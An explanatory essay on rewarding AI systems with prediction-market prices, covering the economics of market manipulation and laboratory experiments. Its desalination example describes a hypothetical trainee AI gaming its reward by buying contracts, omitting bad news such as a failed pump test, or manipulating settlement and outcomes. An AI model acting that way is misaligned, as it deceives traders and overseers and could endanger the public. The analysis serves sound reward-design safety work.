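# Market Prices as Training Rewards for AI Systems That Can Trade

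## How a market price could reward an AI, and how the AI could affect it

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so observers can read the price as a probability. Because these prices are easy to obtain, change by the minute and are available long before the outcome is known, researchers have proposed using them to reward AI systems during training. The AI system does some work, traders judge what the work will lead to, and the resulting price determines the reward. But an AI system that can trade, publish or deal with officials may be able to raise the price without doing better work.

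Suppose a city is building a desalination plant, and an AI model plans the construction. An exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if the plant is supplying drinking water by 30 June, and nothing otherwise. Each time the model writes a new plan, its developer publishes the plan, gives traders an hour to read it, and then rewards the model with the contract's price, so a price of 60 cents gives a reward of 0.60. The model is the trainee, the AI system whose behaviour the reward adjusts. It also has a $1,000 trading account, because part of its job is to hedge the plant's electricity costs.

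### The contract and its price

A binary contract has only two possible payments, here $1 and nothing. A trader who puts the chance of an on-time opening at 70% expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, and so expects to gain 10 cents by buying it at 60 cents. Traders with estimates below 60% sell. The price settles where neither side wants to trade any more, which is why 60 cents is read as "about 60%". This reading is approximate because fees, dislike of risk and the interest lost on money tied up until June all separate the price from traders' estimates, and richer traders' opinions affect the price more.

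Some of these people are informed traders, who know something about the event that the price does not yet reflect. An engineer who watched the pumps fail a test would be one. Others, such as residents who bet on the plant out of civic pride, are noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the event.

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy or sell a stated number of contracts at a stated price. Suppose the last trade was at 60 cents and the book lists offers to sell 200 contracts at 61 cents, 300 at 63 and 500 at 66. The trainee could spend $641 of its $1,000 to buy all 1,000 contracts at once, which would raise the last price to 66 cents.

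An automated market maker does without the list. It is a program that always offers to trade, at a price set by a formula from past purchases. In the best-known formula, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the price of a "yes" contract is

$$p = \frac{e^{y/b}}{e^{y/b} + e^{n/b}}$$

where $y$ and $n$ count the "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far and $b$ is a constant that the operator chooses. Buying "yes" until the price has gone from $p_0$ to $p_1$ costs $b \ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$. A push from 0.60 to 0.80 therefore costs $b \ln 2$, which is $69 if $b$ is 100 and $6,931 if $b$ is 10,000. The buyer does not lose all of that. With $b$ at 100 the $69 buys about 98 contracts, and if 60% was the right probability they are worth $59 on average, so the expected loss is about $10.

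A thin market has few traders and little money, so a small order moves the price a long way. Most questions outside the headlines have thin markets, or none. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, totals election trading on the two largest exchanges through early November 2026. Contracts on the 2028 presidential race had drawn $3.1 billion, while contracts on all the state and local contests of 2028 other than governorships had drawn $7,430. Volume is only a rough guide to thinness, because it counts money that changed hands over months and gives little information about the offers available at any one moment. Trading also grows as the date gets closer, and the same class of contest in 2026 drew $174 million. But a developer wants a price reward while the event is still far off, when a contract on one desalination plant would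 probably have drawn an amount closer to $7,430 than to $3.1 billion.

Settlement decides, from a named source or by a ruling, which side of a contract gets the money. The contract on the plant might name the city's water register as its source. Traders then have to forecast what the register will show, which can differ from whether anyone is drinking the water. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) says the main hazard for ordinary users of prediction markets is people who exploit settlement rules that do not match the common-sense meaning of the question.

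A crowd forecast combines probability estimates from many forecasters who do not trade with one another. On Metaculus, the largest forecasting platform of this kind, the crowd forecast for a yes-or-no question is the median estimate, with recent estimates weighted more heavily. Wealthier forecasters have no extra influence over the median, and one extreme estimate barely moves it. But nobody can make money by betting against a bad estimate, as a trader can when a market price is wrong. Forecasters instead earn scores, and sometimes prizes, for their own accuracy, so those who are right when the crowd is wrong get a better relative score.

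### What the training does with the number

In reinforcement learning, an AI makes many attempts at a task, a reward function assigns a number to each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the AI's parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The algorithm uses only the rewards, so if attempts that included a bet received 0.66 and attempts without one received 0.60, the update makes betting more likely, whether or not the plan improved. This can happen even if nobody intended it and the AI had no prior wish to cheat.

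A price reward is a training reward that the developer computes from a market price or crowd forecast before settlement. The developer can compute an outcome reward only after settlement. Price rewards are attractive mostly because they are available sooner. Training needs thousands of rewards, and the city will open only one plant, in June or later.

Developers can also train a forecaster instead of a planner, which requires a way to grade probabilities. They usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that the plant will open on time scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it does and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster that says 70% has an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, and one that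 exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.25, so a forecaster does better by reporting its honest estimate.

The developer can turn this into a price reward by replacing the result with the market price. This changes the direction of the incentive. A planner whose reward is the price gains when the price rises, while a forecaster graded against the price gains when the price moves towards its forecast, whether up or down.

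### Four signals from one market

The price at the moment the developer asks the question is the hardest to tamper with, because nothing the trainee does afterwards can change it. It is useless for rewarding the planner because it predates the plan, and it mostly rewards a forecaster for copying the price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated how well copying would score on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people and shows them the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. On an index where a constant answer of 50% scores 50 points, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

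A later price reflects more news. Across 3,175 settled questions, Dominus found that the Brier score fell from 0.0843 for the price that forecasters saw to 0.0767 for the price ten days later, an improvement of about 9%. The desalination example also uses a later price as its signal, since the developer reads the price an hour after publishing the plan. This delay gives traders time to absorb the plan, but it also gives the trainee time to influence them.

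The final outcome is what the developer cares about, or close to it. It comes late and is noisy, since a plan with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten. A bet or a rumour can change it only by changing the event or how the market is settled.

Trading profit, the fourth signal, rewards the trainee for disagreeing with the market and being right, so a trainee that copies the market price earns nothing. A trainee that buys 100 contracts at 60 cents and holds them makes $40 if the plant opens on time and loses $60 if it does not. If it instead sells them at 66 cents next week, it makes $6 whatever happens in June. The profit from selling early depends on the later price, so the trainee would make the same $6 if a false rumour had caused the rise.

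### Three ways to interfere

The trainee's most direct way to affect the price is to bet. Price manipulation means trading to move a price because one gains from the price itself. The trainee could do this by spending $69 in the small automated market above, which would raise its reward from 0.60 to 0.80. It would expect to lose $10 on the trade, but the loss would not count in training unless the developer chose to subtract it. Economists' standard reply is that such a manipulator only subsidises the informed traders who then push the price back.

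The trainee can also influence the price through the information it shares or withholds. It could post cheerful progress reports, write to the most active traders, or leave the failed pump test out of the plan. It needs no account or money to do this, and the same methods work as well on a crowd forecast. They are also hard to forbid outright, because the developer wants traders to act on the information in the published plan. Even if every sentence in the plan is accurate, omissions could leave the price too high.

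The remaining channel is to influence the contract's settlement or the event itself. Settlement manipulation means changing the measurement, source or ruling that determines the payout, for instance by persuading a clerk to enter the plant in the water register early. Outcome manipulation means changing the real event. This category is awkward for a planner, whose job is to change the event. The problem is changes that satisfy the contract but would horrify the city, like running water through untested filters on 29 June. Alexander mentions human bettors who used cruder methods, threatening journalists into covering up information that would have lost them their bets, but considers such cases rare. Traders who foresee such interference will move the price before it happens, so a plan that makes a rigged settlement more likely can raise a price reward months before the rigging.

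### AI forecasters and AI traders in 2026

This is a practical concern because AI systems are reasonably good at judging what markets price. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that in October 2025 superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, still had a modest lead on ForecastBench over the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

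By July 2026 that lead had mostly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the first time an AI system had done so under its own developer's name.

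Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its points are fair. First, the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. Second, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests that the model added little to the price, although Dominus points out that a correlation cannot establish how a model reached its forecast. Of 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus examined, 442 did significantly worse than the market prices their forecasters had seen, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

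Metaculus has more recent comparisons with humans, because it runs new tournaments in which ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", answer the same questions as the AI entries, or bots. Zero on its head-to-head score means equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots scored −20.03. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the bot team scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, and that it hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, put the summer gap at 0.26 points (p = 0.935). Individual Pros did a little better than the team figure implies, since four of the ten still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

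De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and cautions that these tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict tests. Most of the leading entries are specialised systems built around a general model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models only about six months behind them and expects those to match top humans by the end of the year. This matters for a price reward because the AI being trained will often be a general model, and if it forecasts about as well as the experts, fewer people can tell when its bets are a bluff. Other people's AI forecasters may be able to detect those bluffs instead.

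AI systems are also getting access to prediction markets, which are growing fast. Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports. In September the investing app Public began to let its customers' AI agents trade Kalshi contracts. Grigera Naón's *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (2026) describes how the product works: the customer states a strategy, the agent turns it into fixed rules, and nothing runs until the customer approves them. The agent cannot trade outside those rules, so it has much less freedom than the trainee in the example.

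Forecasting startups trade with their own money. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but the founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his system had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Alexander adds that a person who finds a mispriced contract can often put in only a few thousand dollars before the mispricing is gone, which suggests that roughly this amount can move such a price.

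## The argument that manipulators subsidise informed traders

If manipulators subsidise informed traders, the chance of winning that money should also draw more informed traders into the market. Robin Hanson, who devised the automated market maker formula above, and the economist Ryan Oprea modelled this argument formally in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009). In their model, other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. The average of the manipulator's possible targets has no effect on the market price, and more uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate because it raises the return to becoming informed. An earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), made the stronger claim that this uncertainty does increase accuracy.

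### Kyle's market

Hanson and Oprea adapted a model from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), which studies how quickly private information gets into prices. The model has three kinds of participant. One informed trader knows what the contract is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers, who are competing dealers with no private information, see only the sum of everyone's orders, set a single price and fill the orders at that price.

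The "worth" $v$ of a contract that pays $1 or nothing is the probability that someone with the informed trader's knowledge would give to it paying out. Before trading starts, everyone else knows only that $v$ is normally distributed around the opening price $p_0$, with standard deviation $\sigma_v$. This is an approximation, because a normal distribution leaves a small chance that the contract is worth more than $1. The noise traders' combined order $u$ averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma_u$.

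The informed trader chooses an order $x$ without seeing $u$. Heavy buying suggests to the market makers that the informed trader has good news, so they raise the price by some amount $\lambda$ for each contract in the total:

$$p = p_0 + \lambda(x + u)$$

The informed trader therefore expects a profit of $(v - p_0 - \lambda x)\,x$. This is largest at $x = (v - p_0)/2\lambda$, the order that on average moves the price halfway from $p_0$ to $v$. Meanwhile, competition forces the market makers to set the price equal to their best estimate of $v$, given the total they see. Only one value of $\lambda$ is consistent with both conditions, and it also fixes the informed trader's expected profit:

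$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}, \qquad \text{expected profit} = \frac{\sigma_v \sigma_u}{2}$$

Suppose the desalination contract opens in this market at 60 cents, with $\sigma_v = 0.20$ and $\sigma_u = 100$ contracts. Each contract bought raises the price by a tenth of a cent, and the informed trader expects to make $0.20 \times 100 / 2 = \$10$. If the engineer who saw the pumps fail knows that the right probability is 40%, the engineer should sell 100 contracts. The engineer expects this sale to lower the price to 50 cents, for a gain of 10 cents per contract.

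Kyle showed that one round of trading removes half of the variance in $v$, so the typical gap between the price and $v$ falls from 20 cents to about 14. The amount of noise does not affect this reduction. If the noise orders were twice as large, the engineer could hide an order twice as large among them. This would double the profit but leave the price equally accurate.

### A manipulator with a secret target

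Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator to this market. The manipulator makes or loses money on contracts like anyone else, but also has a quadratic preference about the price $p$. This preference can be written as a penalty of $w(p - t)^2$, where $t$ is the manipulator's target price and $w$ measures how much the manipulator cares. The penalty for missing the target by 20 cents is four times the penalty for missing it by 10. The other traders know $w$, the average target $\bar t$ and the spread of possible targets, but they don't know $t$.

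A simplified version, with one round of trading, Kyle's single informed trader and a manipulator who knows nothing about $v$, is enough to show why the average target drops out. (The full model also lets traders choose how much effort to put into research, and allows for some irrational trading.) The manipulator's best order is

$$z = 2w(\bar t - p_0) + \frac{w(t - \bar t)}{1 + \lambda w}$$

The first term depends only on what everybody knows, so the market makers can calculate it and subtract it from the total before they set the price. The second term, the surprise, moves the price by $\lambda$ per contract, like any other order they cannot explain, but surprises average out to zero.

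Suppose traders think a contractor on the desalination project wants a price of about 80 cents, give or take 20, and that $w$ is 773, so the contractor would give up about $31 to avoid missing that price by 20 cents. With the same ordinary noise as before, everyone expects the contractor to buy 309 contracts. If the target is 80 cents, the contractor does so, and the price stays at 60 cents on average. A contractor who wants a price of $1 buys 409 contracts and raises the average price to 67 cents.

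Even a contractor who would be content with a price of 60 cents has to buy 209 contracts, and the price still averages only 53 cents because the other traders were expecting more buying. Once traders expect a manipulator to push the price up, the manipulator has to keep buying just to stop it from falling.

### Where the manipulator's money goes

The contractor's surprises are noise to everyone else. In this example they have a standard deviation of 100 contracts, the same as the ordinary noise orders. The variances of independent orders add, so the total noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100^2 + 100^2} \approx 141$ contracts, and the informed trader's expected profit rises from \$10 to $0.20 \times 141/2 \approx \$14.1$.

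The contractor pays for this with an expected trading loss of $7.07. The informed trader collects $4.14 of it, and the other $2.93 goes to the ordinary noise traders, who lose less because each order now moves the price less.

So far the manipulator has not made the price more accurate. The engineer's larger orders exactly offset the extra noise, so the typical error is still about 14 cents. Any improvement has to come from research. Suppose that anyone can find out $v$ by spending $6 worth of time on the pump records, and that everybody can see how many people have done so. Without the contractor, one researcher earns $10, but two would compete and earn $4.71 each, less than the $6 cost, so the second stays away. With the contractor in the market, two researchers earn $6.67 each, which covers their costs. A third would reduce this to $4.08 each, so a third stays away.

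| | No manipulator, one researcher | Manipulator, one researcher | Manipulator, two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price change per 100 contracts | 10.0 cents | 7.1 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Each researcher's profit before costs | $10.00 | $14.14 | $6.67 |
| Manipulator's expected trading loss | none | $7.07 | $6.67 |
| Typical remaining error in the price | 14.1 cents | 14.1 cents | 11.5 cents |

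If the research cost $7 instead of $6, the second researcher would stay away with or without the manipulator, so the manipulator would add nothing to accuracy. In this simplified market, therefore, a manipulator can improve accuracy, as in the second result, but does not always do so.

Hanson also made the argument without equations in "Foul Play in Information Markets", a chapter of *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006). He describes a manipulator as just another noise trader. When other traders expect more noise, they bet more on what they already know and work harder to learn more. Hanson adds that markets with more noise trading tend to be more accurate, other things being equal. This only weakly supports the mechanism, since a popular subject could attract both noise traders and informed ones.

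The economists Erik Snowberg, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz trace some failures of prediction markets to a lack of noise traders, which leaves people with too little reason to look for private information. Hanson quotes the passage in *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

### One price and the average of many prices

Another of Hanson's posts, *Rah Price Manipulators*, reconciles this argument with the fact that large orders move prices. It separates the effects of manipulation after the fact (ex post) from its effects in advance (ex ante). Ex post, with everyone else's actions held fixed, a manipulator who buys more raises the price. Ex ante, averaged over everything the manipulator might want and everything the traders might know, the possibility of manipulation makes the price more accurate, because it has already led other traders to bet more and learn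 more. The contractor who wanted a price of $1 did raise it by 7 cents, but according to the argument, contractors with lower targets cancel this out on average, while the extra research remains.

A reader of the post asked how the market could tell a manipulator from an insider with knowledge that nobody else could obtain by research, and why it would cancel out the manipulator's trades but not the insider's. The reply was "Ex post, it doesn't; ex ante, it does." The pricing rule in Kyle's market cannot distinguish the two, because $\lambda$ applies to every unexpected contract, whoever buys it. Giberson observed in *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend* that on real exchanges, too, even someone with full access to the trading records would struggle to distinguish a rich manipulator from a rich trader who simply disagrees with the market.

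The effect of manipulation on a single price therefore depends on how strongly other traders suspect it. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a manipulator who wants the price as high as possible and does not care about trading losses at all. Their example is an assistant professor up for tenure, with a market on how many citations the professor's paper will receive. The market uses Hanson's scoring-rule design, and the difficult case is when the manipulator trades first and an honest trader second. If the honest trader knows that the first trader is a manipulator, the manipulation has no effect. If the honest trader has no suspicion, the manipulator imitates someone with the best possible news, and the honest trader believes it. If the honest trader is unsure, the manipulator may sometimes imitate someone with slightly less good news, which is easier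 to believe.

In the unsure case, a price can be right on average and still reward the manipulator. Suppose the price starts at 60%, an honest first trader has a one-in-five chance of holding news that justifies 90%, and the second trader has no news and believes there is a 10% chance that the first is a manipulator. If the first trader moves the price to 90%, the second calculates that the move is honest with probability $0.18/(0.18 + 0.10)$, or about 64%, and brings the price back to 79%. A manipulator therefore gains 19 points. In the remaining 72% of cases, the first trader is honest and lacks the good news, and the price falls to 52.5%. The average price over all cases is exactly 60%.

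Accuracy falls in this example because honest good news also raises the price to at most 79%, and the example does not allow for extra research that could make up for this. Huang and Shoham point out that Hanson and Oprea's results concern average accuracy and do not apply to scoring-rule markets. They add that the first result is unsurprising given the model's assumption that everyone knows the mean and variance of the manipulator's target.

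### Why accuracy may not be enough

Zitzewitz, then at Stanford, replied to Giberson's post with *Is Manipulation Good for a Prediction Market? Accuracy Isn't Everything*, as Giberson noted in *More on Prediction Market Manipulation*. The objection in the title holds even if Hanson and Oprea are right about accuracy.

Hanson's chapter concedes that manipulation could reduce the average error in prices while increasing the harm that the errors do. His example is a market on whether terrorists will attack. If the attackers push the price furthest from the truth when they are planning their largest attacks, the market could become better at predicting attacks in general but worse at predicting the largest ones. The desalination contract has the same weakness, since it pays nothing whether the plant opens a day late or a year late. A contractor who pushes the price hardest when a long delay is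 likely would concentrate the errors where they do the city the most harm.

Manipulation can also make people distrust accurate prices and stop using them, so that any gain in accuracy is of little use to them. Giberson thought that the mere possibility of manipulation attaches an implied asterisk to every price. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which people playing managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

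### Five premises

Hanson's post presents the argument as a reasonable presumption and not as a guarantee. A commenter on Overcoming Bias quoted the paper's own list of assumptions, which includes traders who are indifferent to risk, no budget limits, no trading costs, and a single manipulator whose strength of desire everyone knows. Kyle's set-up builds in others, such as a contract value that no trader can change. Outside the model, the argument rests on five premises:

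1. Traders are not systematically wrong about the manipulator's direction and strength.
2. Informed traders have enough money, and knowledge that does not come from the price.
3. They have time to act before anyone reads the price.
4. The manipulator cannot change what the contract pays on.
5. The manipulator does not supply the evidence that others rely on.

The result about the average target depends on the first premise, because the market makers can subtract only the push they expect. In the market with 141 contracts of noise, suppose they expect a manipulator to buy 200 contracts on average when the true average is 300. The price will then be about 7 cents too high on average until they notice. Traders can misjudge individual manipulators as long as their overestimates and underestimates balance, but they have little basis for getting that balance right when they meet a new kind of manipulator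 or one whose motives they do not know.

The informed trader needs more money because he has to bet more to offset the extra noise. The engineer who would have sold 100 contracts now needs to sell 141. If informed traders keep their old order sizes, because their accounts are small or they dislike risk, the typical error in the example rises from 14.1 cents to 16.3. Kyle noted that his result about noise would disappear if the informed trader were averse to risk, and Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) raised the same objection to Hanson's theory.

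Someone who was evidently one of the theory's authors replied under that post that the model is about thin markets, where trades are much smaller than any trader's wealth and people should hardly mind the risk. (The reply has "risk averse" where the argument needs "risk neutral".) Bayesian Investor answered that people dislike losses even when the stakes are small, citing work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The argument in Hanson's chapter requires only a few traders with a lot of money or enough traders with a little. A contract on one desalination plant might have neither, and Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in the laboratory that well-funded manipulators can destroy a market's accuracy.

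The past accuracy of prediction markets offers limited reassurance about large manipulators. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from exchanges such as the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which capped each trader at a few thousand dollars.

Even rich traders don't help if they base their beliefs on the price, because a manipulation then persuades the people who should bet against it. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that later trades will undo part of a manipulation, but that some of the effect can last because traders have learned from the false price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* simulates a related danger, in which a large biased trader bets among people who partly follow the market.

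Prices take time to absorb information even when informed traders have both money and knowledge. Kyle also analysed a market with many rounds of trading, in which the informed trader spreads out the orders to avoid revealing the secret. When trading is continuous, information enters the price at a constant rate, so half of the original variance remains halfway through and the price reflects all the information only at the end. The second result also depends on research, which takes time. Hanson's chapter cites a review which found that past attempts at manipulation had little visible effect on prices "except during a short transition phase". If the developer of the desalination planner reads the price an hour after the plan comes out, that phase could still be under way.

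The fourth premise ensures that the manipulator loses money on the trade. The engineer profits from the gap between the price and $v$, and the model treats $v$ as a fact that trading cannot alter. But a contractor who can get the plant declared open early makes 40 cents on every contract bought at 60 cents. The engineer, who sold because the pumps do not work, loses that money despite being right about them.

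Legal scholars make a similar distinction. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, call manipulation by trading alone "usually self-defeating", but they want exchanges to refuse contracts on outcomes that traders can influence. In the model in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a manipulator who can move the price on which a contract settles makes a profit, partly at the expense of people who trade for other reasons.

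Without the fifth premise, extra research may not bring traders closer to the truth. If everything they know about the plant comes from the contractor's progress reports, more research means reading the same reports more carefully, and better-paid researchers will agree more closely on the wrong number. Nobody bets against the inflated price, because nobody has reason to think it is inflated. Hanson's chapter treats lying as a separate problem from manipulation. He argues that traders should judge advice by the adviser's record and incentives, as they would have to in any other forecasting institution, but accepts that an adviser who can hold a hidden trading position may be less trustworthy. The trainee in the desalination example has its own trading account and also writes the plan from which traders learn about the project.

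## Laboratory tests of whether traders correct a manipulator

Economists can test part of this argument by running small markets with students. They decide what each trader knows about the asset and pay some traders to distort the price. Because they also set the asset's value, they can measure how far the price ends up from it. Such markets can test the first premise, that traders are not systematically wrong about the manipulator. They can also test whether informed traders have enough money to counteract the manipulation.

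### Manipulators whose aim everyone knew

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), by Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter, reported the earliest of these experiments. Twelve students traded an asset with three possible values. Half of them learned that one of the values was wrong and the other half learned that another was wrong, so the traders could identify the true value only by combining their information. In the manipulated markets, some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. They bid higher, as expected, but the other traders responded by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade, and the market stayed as accurate as before.

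The first premise held here, but under easy conditions. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that the other traders knew the direction of the bias and so knew which way to correct. The manipulators also lost money on their bad trades, and each had a reason to leave the expensive buying to the other manipulators.

Deck and colleagues say that the unmanipulated markets identified the asset's value. Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan say in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* that they did so only in part. If Choo and colleagues are right, a manipulator had less accuracy to destroy.

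### Misleading the people who watch

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, tested whether manipulators could mislead people watching the market. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, describe the design and report a follow-up. Eight traders each began with 200 units of money and two tickets. The tickets were equally likely to all pay 100 units or all pay nothing. Each trader received a private clue, black or white, which pointed to the right value two times in three. Five observers without clues watched the trading and predicted the value, earning 250 units if they were right.

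Anyone who saw all eight clues could work out the best possible price. Each black clue doubles the odds that the tickets pay 100, and each white clue halves them. Five black and three white clues therefore give odds of 4 to 1 and a price of 80, while six black and two white give odds of 16 to 1 and a price of 94.

Oprea and colleagues ran three sessions of 16 rounds with manipulators and three without. In the sessions with manipulators, four of the eight traders also had a target of 0 or 100, and they earned up to 200 extra units for getting the observers' average prediction close to it. The target was right in half of the rounds, so it gave no information about the tickets.

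Manipulators with a target of 100 raised the average price by 7 points compared with the unmanipulated sessions, while those with a target of 0 had no effect on it. The two targets were equally common, so manipulation raised prices by about 3.5 points overall, and the other traders did not fully correct it. Even so, Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

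Their abstract describes the observers as "guided only by market prices", but the observers also saw every bid and offer as it arrived. In the follow-up, Tila and Porter showed new students recorded price histories from the same markets. Their regression estimates how often each group predicted the value that the clues implied. When all eight clues agreed, the estimates without manipulators are 89% for observers who watched live and 83% for those who saw only the price history. With manipulators, they fall to 82% and 55% respectively, and the 55% is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Groups of three who saw the price history and decided together did no better than individuals who saw it.

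The fall from 89% to 82% also fits poorly with the original finding, because in this regression manipulators significantly weakened the live observers' forecasts (p = 0.006). The larger loss came from hiding the bids and offers. Manipulators with a target of 100 made noticeably higher bids, and those with a target of 0 made noticeably lower offers, so live observers could spot the attempt and discount it. A training algorithm that receives only the price lacks this information, as did the students who saw only the price history.

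### A manipulator with nothing to lose

Deck and colleagues used the same kind of ticket and clues, but designed the market to favour the manipulator. Each of the eight ordinary traders had 300 units and could create new tickets by setting aside enough money to pay out on them. The manipulator had 1,200 units. Forecasters watched the market and divided a budget between the two outcomes, and the manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong one. If they put everything on it, the manipulator earned $12.50 for a three-minute round.

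| | Oprea and colleagues | Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active manipulators | Four of the eight traders | One, in addition to eight traders |
| Share of the market's cash | Half, in four accounts | One third, in one account |
| Manipulator's knowledge | One clue, like everyone else | The true value |
| Manipulator's target | Right half of the time | Always the wrong value |
| Trading losses | Reduce the manipulator's pay | Have no effect on pay |
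| Sessions with manipulators | Three | One |

Four people took turns as the manipulator in 16 of the 20 rounds, and the other four rounds had none. The traders knew that a manipulator might be active but not when. Deck and colleagues also ran two control sessions without manipulators. In one of them, they gave each trader 450 units to check whether extra cash alone would upset the market.

Traders did not correct the manipulators' effect on prices. In the control sessions, the correlation between the average price in a round and the price that all the clues implied was 0.69 with the smaller accounts and 0.59 with the larger ones. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Forecasters who were new to the experiment did worse than if they had ignored the market, since the correlation between their investments and the truth was −0.51. Forecasters with experience from an earlier session avoided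 this, but their investments had no significant correlation with the truth.

The error can also be calculated from the average prices that Deck and colleagues list for each round. In the 16 rounds with an active manipulator, the average price was about 37 points from the one that the clues implied. In the two control sessions, which used the same sets of clues with the colours swapped, the errors were about 30 and 32 points. A constant price of 50 would have been 36 points away. The manipulators therefore removed all the useful information from the price, but the unmanipulated prices were only slightly better than no forecast. They were too high and too close to the middle, and were useful mostly because they were higher when the evidence was stronger.

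Money alone doesn't explain why these manipulators succeeded where the earlier ones failed, because the four manipulators in the 2008 experiment together held a larger share of the cash. But each of the four would have preferred someone else to pay for moving the price. A single manipulator who doesn't care about losses has no such reason to hold back.

The target probably mattered as well. In the simplified version of Hanson and Oprea's model, the surprises in the manipulator's orders are unrelated to the contract's value. A manipulator who always wants the wrong price pushes it in the opposite direction from the clues. These pushes may average close to zero over many rounds, but each one works against the information that the other traders have. Because Deck and colleagues changed the budget, the pay, the knowledge and the target at once, their experiment cannot separate these effects.

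A planner rewarded with the market price differs in that it always has an incentive to raise the price. Traders who know this can correct in the right direction, as they did in the 2006 experiment, although they still have to guess how far the planner will try to raise it.

The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active. The ordinary traders, rather than being subsidized by them, lost 9% of their money on average. This is probably because the manipulators knew the true value, so they could buy below it or sell above it while keeping the price near the middle. No other trader knew enough to make money reliably by correcting them. A trainee that knows more about its own plan than any trader does could have the same advantage.

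Once again, the bids and offers were still informative. Manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers. In the manipulated rounds, the balance between bids and offers still differed significantly with the tickets' true value, while the average price did not. The five forecasters who earned the most had followed this balance and ignored the price. The number of trades was another clue, since it rose from about 16 per round to about 26. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit observers who trust the bids and offers. A manipulator who knew that observers were watching the bids and offers would have a reason to distort those too.

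### Moving the price at one moment

The manipulators in the 2006 experiment had to raise the median price of a whole round. It should be easier to raise only the last price, because the manipulator needs to outbid the other traders for just a few seconds. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, tested this with 96 students in eight sessions of 16 rounds. Each session had 12 traders and an asset worth 20, 40 or 80 units, and each trader knew one value that was wrong. A manipulator's pay for a round was

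$$15\,(P_{\text{close}} - P_{\text{median}}) + 250$$

where $P_{\text{close}}$ was the price of the last trade and $P_{\text{median}}$ the median price. A last purchase at 10 units above the median therefore added 150 units, however bad a trade it was.

This manipulation succeeded. It made closing prices less accurate and the market less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. Ordinary traders seem to have tried to profit by trading against the manipulators, but not enough to prevent the damage. This experiment is the closest of the group to the desalination example, in which the developer reads the price exactly an hour after publishing the plan. A trainee that knows when the price will be read can save its money until then.

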